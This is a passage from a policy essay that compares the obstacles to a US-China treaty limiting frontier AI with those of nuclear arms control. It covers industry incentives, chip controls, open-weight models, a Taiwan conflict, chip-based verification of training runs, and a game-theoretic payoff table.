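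On the other hand, Amodei has asked Congress to slow his work down, which the director of a weapons laboratory never did. The law he proposes consists of risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with much the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and slower development at the frontier. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions".

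A company that fears its rivals more than it fears regulation can gain from a rule that binds them all. Amodei wants a slower race, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A coalition for a slower pace could count on some of the leading companies, but all of them would probably oppose a coalition for a halt.

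Allies are less of an obstacle than they were for Obama. Japan and South Korea feared that a smaller American arsenal would leave them exposed, but most allies do not similarly depend on American frontier models for their defence. The armed forces, however, may come to resist limits on AI more strongly than they resisted cuts to warheads. The Joint Chiefs could accept about 1,000 deployed weapons because they knew roughly how many they needed for deterrence, but no general can yet say how capable an AI system has to be before a better one stops mattering. Overall, organised interests are likely to be a bigger obstacle to restraining AI than they were to cutting warheads.

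### The laggard's fear of a freeze

Russia refused deeper cuts mainly because it feared being weaker at lower numbers. A limit on AI would similarly freeze China in second place. The Soviet Union raised this objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946, because the United States would have kept its bombs while the new control system took shape, and Soviet scientists would have had to stop before building a bomb.

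How bad second place would be depends on whether the gap is measured in models or chips. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the gap in chips may be much larger. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips and wants it to stay there. Suppose a treaty stopped all new training but let everyone run existing models. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, it could run five times as many copies of a model for research, business or war, so a treaty that looked equal would preserve a large American advantage.

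The United States could address this by selling China chips with built-in monitoring, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear energy in exchange for inspections. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering reluctant states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

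The roles have partly reversed since Berlin, where the stronger country offered limits and the weaker one refused them. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi came to Washington in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The country in second place gives up little by calling for restraint, so Xi's words are weak evidence that he would accept binding limits. But they make it harder to argue that China would refuse even to discuss them. The leading country fears giving up its advantage for nothing. Bessent says the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

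Lifland recommends that the United States pause its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate, and resume research slowly if China seemed determined to race. In 2007, supporters of abolition made a similar argument for American nuclear cuts, but American restraint had little visible effect on Russia or China. The United States would give up more by pausing AI research than by retiring surplus warheads, so a pause would be a more convincing signal. It would also use up the time that the American lead provides.

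A coalition to restrain AI would face almost the same obstacle. It could be somewhat easier to deal with than Russia's fear, because the gap between the leading models is still narrow and nobody yet depends on the future systems that a treaty would forbid.

### Developers outside the coalition

An AI treaty between the United States and China would have an advantage that New START lacked. Most of the world's frontier developers are in those two countries, so the agreement would include the rival each worries about most, and neither would have to match two opponents at once.

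Developers outside the coalition would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The nuclear powers had more time, since there were still only nine of them six decades after the first bomb.

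Published models shorten the time further. The developer of an open-weight model releases the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough chips can run it and train it further. No nuclear power has ever made a working warhead publicly available. Scher and colleagues counted two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as close to the frontier in 2025. Even if a coalition froze development tomorrow, outsiders would have a very capable starting point that the coalition could not take back.

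The coalition could best restrain outsiders by controlling chips. Outsiders can copy a model for nothing, but they need thousands of specialised chips to train a better one, and only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. If the United States, China and the main manufacturing countries all refused to sell, outsiders would progress slowly. This would work best before the chips had spread. Third parties are therefore a smaller obstacle at first than they are to nuclear abolition, but the obstacle is likely to grow.

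### Taiwan, Ukraine and chip controls

War did more than anything else to end the existing limits on nuclear weapons, though it did not stop Obama's second treaty. There are no limits on AI to end yet, so for now disputes over other issues matter mainly because they can keep talks from starting.

They have not done so this year. In September the two governments agreed on the incident channel in the same week that they discussed trade and military communications, even though their disputes over trade and Taiwan continued. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. Bessent insisted in November that competition over AI would not affect the understanding about military decisions. That understanding does not yet require either side to give anything up, so it is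 easy to protect. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have tariffs to settle.

A war over Taiwan would be far more damaging. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so the fighting could destroy the supply chain that a coalition would rely on to track those chips. The war would probably also end any inspections. Russia suspended New START while the United States was arming Ukraine, and China would be very unlikely to let American inspectors into its data centres while American weapons were killing Chinese sailors.

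Ukraine matters less here because Russia is not among the leading developers of AI. The chip controls are the more immediate link. Like missile defence, they are a unilateral measure that one side regards as protection and the other as an attempt to keep it down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes analysts who say that the two countries share a risk but that competition could still get in the way. A coalition to restrain AI would face this obstacle too, and the nuclear record suggests that it would do most of its harm after a treaty was in force.

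### Checking and enforcing a limit

The lack of a plan for verifying and enforcing abolition ranked last among the nuclear obstacles, but it ranks near the top for AI. This is because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but cannot use those images to determine what the chips in a data centre are doing.

The verification method that researchers have worked out in most detail relies on monitoring chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training and that the developer keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the record and that the record complies with the rules. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory so that no developer could stockpile them secretly.

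The limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose is low enough to give the coalition a wide margin of safety if inspectors miss some violations. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a cheat would need about 400 of these chips for a month to reach the limit. At 2025 prices they would cost around $12.5 million, and they would fit in a small building, so some violations would surely go unseen. But a run of that size was far behind the frontier even in 2025. A run a hundred times larger would need 40,000 chips, which are much harder to hide because they cost more than $1 billion and use as much electricity as a town.

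The margin would not last by itself. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today after a little over four years, and the margin would be gone. Nuclear inspectors never faced this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. The proposed ban on research is meant to address it, but that ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and rely on spies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills. But interviews would not cover research done automatically by software, which the companies are trying to build.

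Inspection can also reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating but not so much that it exposes a state to attack, and that for many weapons no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They find this trade-off in the Cold War, in the period between the world wars and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991. Russia's refusal to open its bomber bunkers during the New START talks fits their argument. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, how to steal them and which military projects use them. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy, both of which are true of AI.

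Monitoring devices on the chips might reduce this problem, since they could report that no forbidden training had taken place without revealing anything else. Scher and colleagues want to develop such devices but expect that inspectors would need physical access at first. Each government would also have to trust the devices even though the other has excellent hackers.

Enforcement looks no easier than it did in Schelling's disarmed world. The United States and China would run the coalition's council and would also be the two states most able to break its rules. Either could punish Brazil for building a secret data centre. If China caught the United States cheating, it could impose sanctions, steal the new model or resume its own development. The threat to resume might deter a state that was only slightly ahead, but it would not help much against one that had already finished developing the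 model.

### Whether the nuclear record misleads

Some people who want a coalition reject this comparison. They point out that abolition required nine governments to give up weapons they had relied on for decades, whereas a limit on AI would require governments not to build something that nobody has. Preventing a weapon is usually easier than removing it. The NPT has done far better at keeping other states from getting the bomb than at disarming the five that already had it.

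They also argue that a state has a selfish reason not to build an AI it cannot control. A bomb harms the enemy, and its owner can leave it in a bunker, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill the people who built it. Governments that believed this would need much less persuading to stop, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of two rivals values winning the race at 100, losing it at −50 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and any race brings the same risk of catastrophe.

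| Chance of catastrophe | Both stop | Both race | Race while the rival stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 15 | 89 |
| 5% | 0 | −26 | 45 |
| 10% | 0 | −78 | −10 |

If the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, neither government wants a treaty. At 5%, both want one, but each would gain by cheating. At 10%, neither gains by cheating, and each will stop developing AI if it is sure the other has. Many experts put the risk at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, so an agreement could be easier to keep than any nuclear treaty.

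The example also shows why this is not enough. In every row, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so even two frightened governments need a way to check on each other. They would also have to agree about the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and since then the two governments have agreed only to talk. Trump says that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and in the table, the more a government values winning, the higher the risk must be before it holds back. Giving up better AI could mean giving up cures and economic growth, whereas giving up nuclear weapons, which brought their owners no income, would have saved money.

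The Baruch Plan is a counterexample to the argument from prevention. It also tried to stop an arms race before it began, and it failed when only one country had the bomb. The later NPT worked largely because the two superpowers agreed to keep the bomb from others while they kept building their own. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep frontier AI from everyone else. That might well be achievable, but it would not slow the two countries most likely to build something dangerous.

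The nuclear record could also make restraint look too easy. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison warned against applying nuclear lessons mechanically, because private companies develop AI, anyone can copy software, and the technology moves too fast for the slow diplomacy of the Cold War. They recommended early talks between the American and Chinese leaders, much like those that have now begun. Their point about speed is hard to answer. New START was a modest treaty between two governments with decades of practice, yet it took effect 22 months after the Prague speech. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the operations needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of seven in that time.

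These objections change some of the verdicts more than others. If leaders came to see AI as a danger to themselves, the lagging side's fear and companies' resistance would shrink, and senators might ask for less, but verification would still be difficult. The percentages in the table are rough estimates of how likely each verdict is to be right for a US-China treaty limiting frontier AI.

| Nuclear obstacle | Its form for AI | Verdict | Confidence |
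|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate's two-thirds rule | The same rule, with chip controls as a likely price | Carries over | 75% |
| Dependence on one president and a small elite | Voluntary accord under Trump, but possible support from people who fear for their jobs | Weakens | 55% |
| Resistance from laboratories, armed services and allies | Companies and investors whose wealth depends on better models | Grows | 70% |
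| Russian fear of American strength | Chinese fear of a permanent second place, and American fear of losing the lead | Carries over | 65% |
| States outside the talks | Open-weight models and developers in other countries | Weakens at first, then grows | 60% |
| War and treaty violations | Taiwan and chip controls | Carries over, mostly as a threat to a treaty already in force | 60% |
| No agreed plan for verifying and enforcing zero | Hidden training runs, research bans and inspections that expose secrets | Grows most | 80% |
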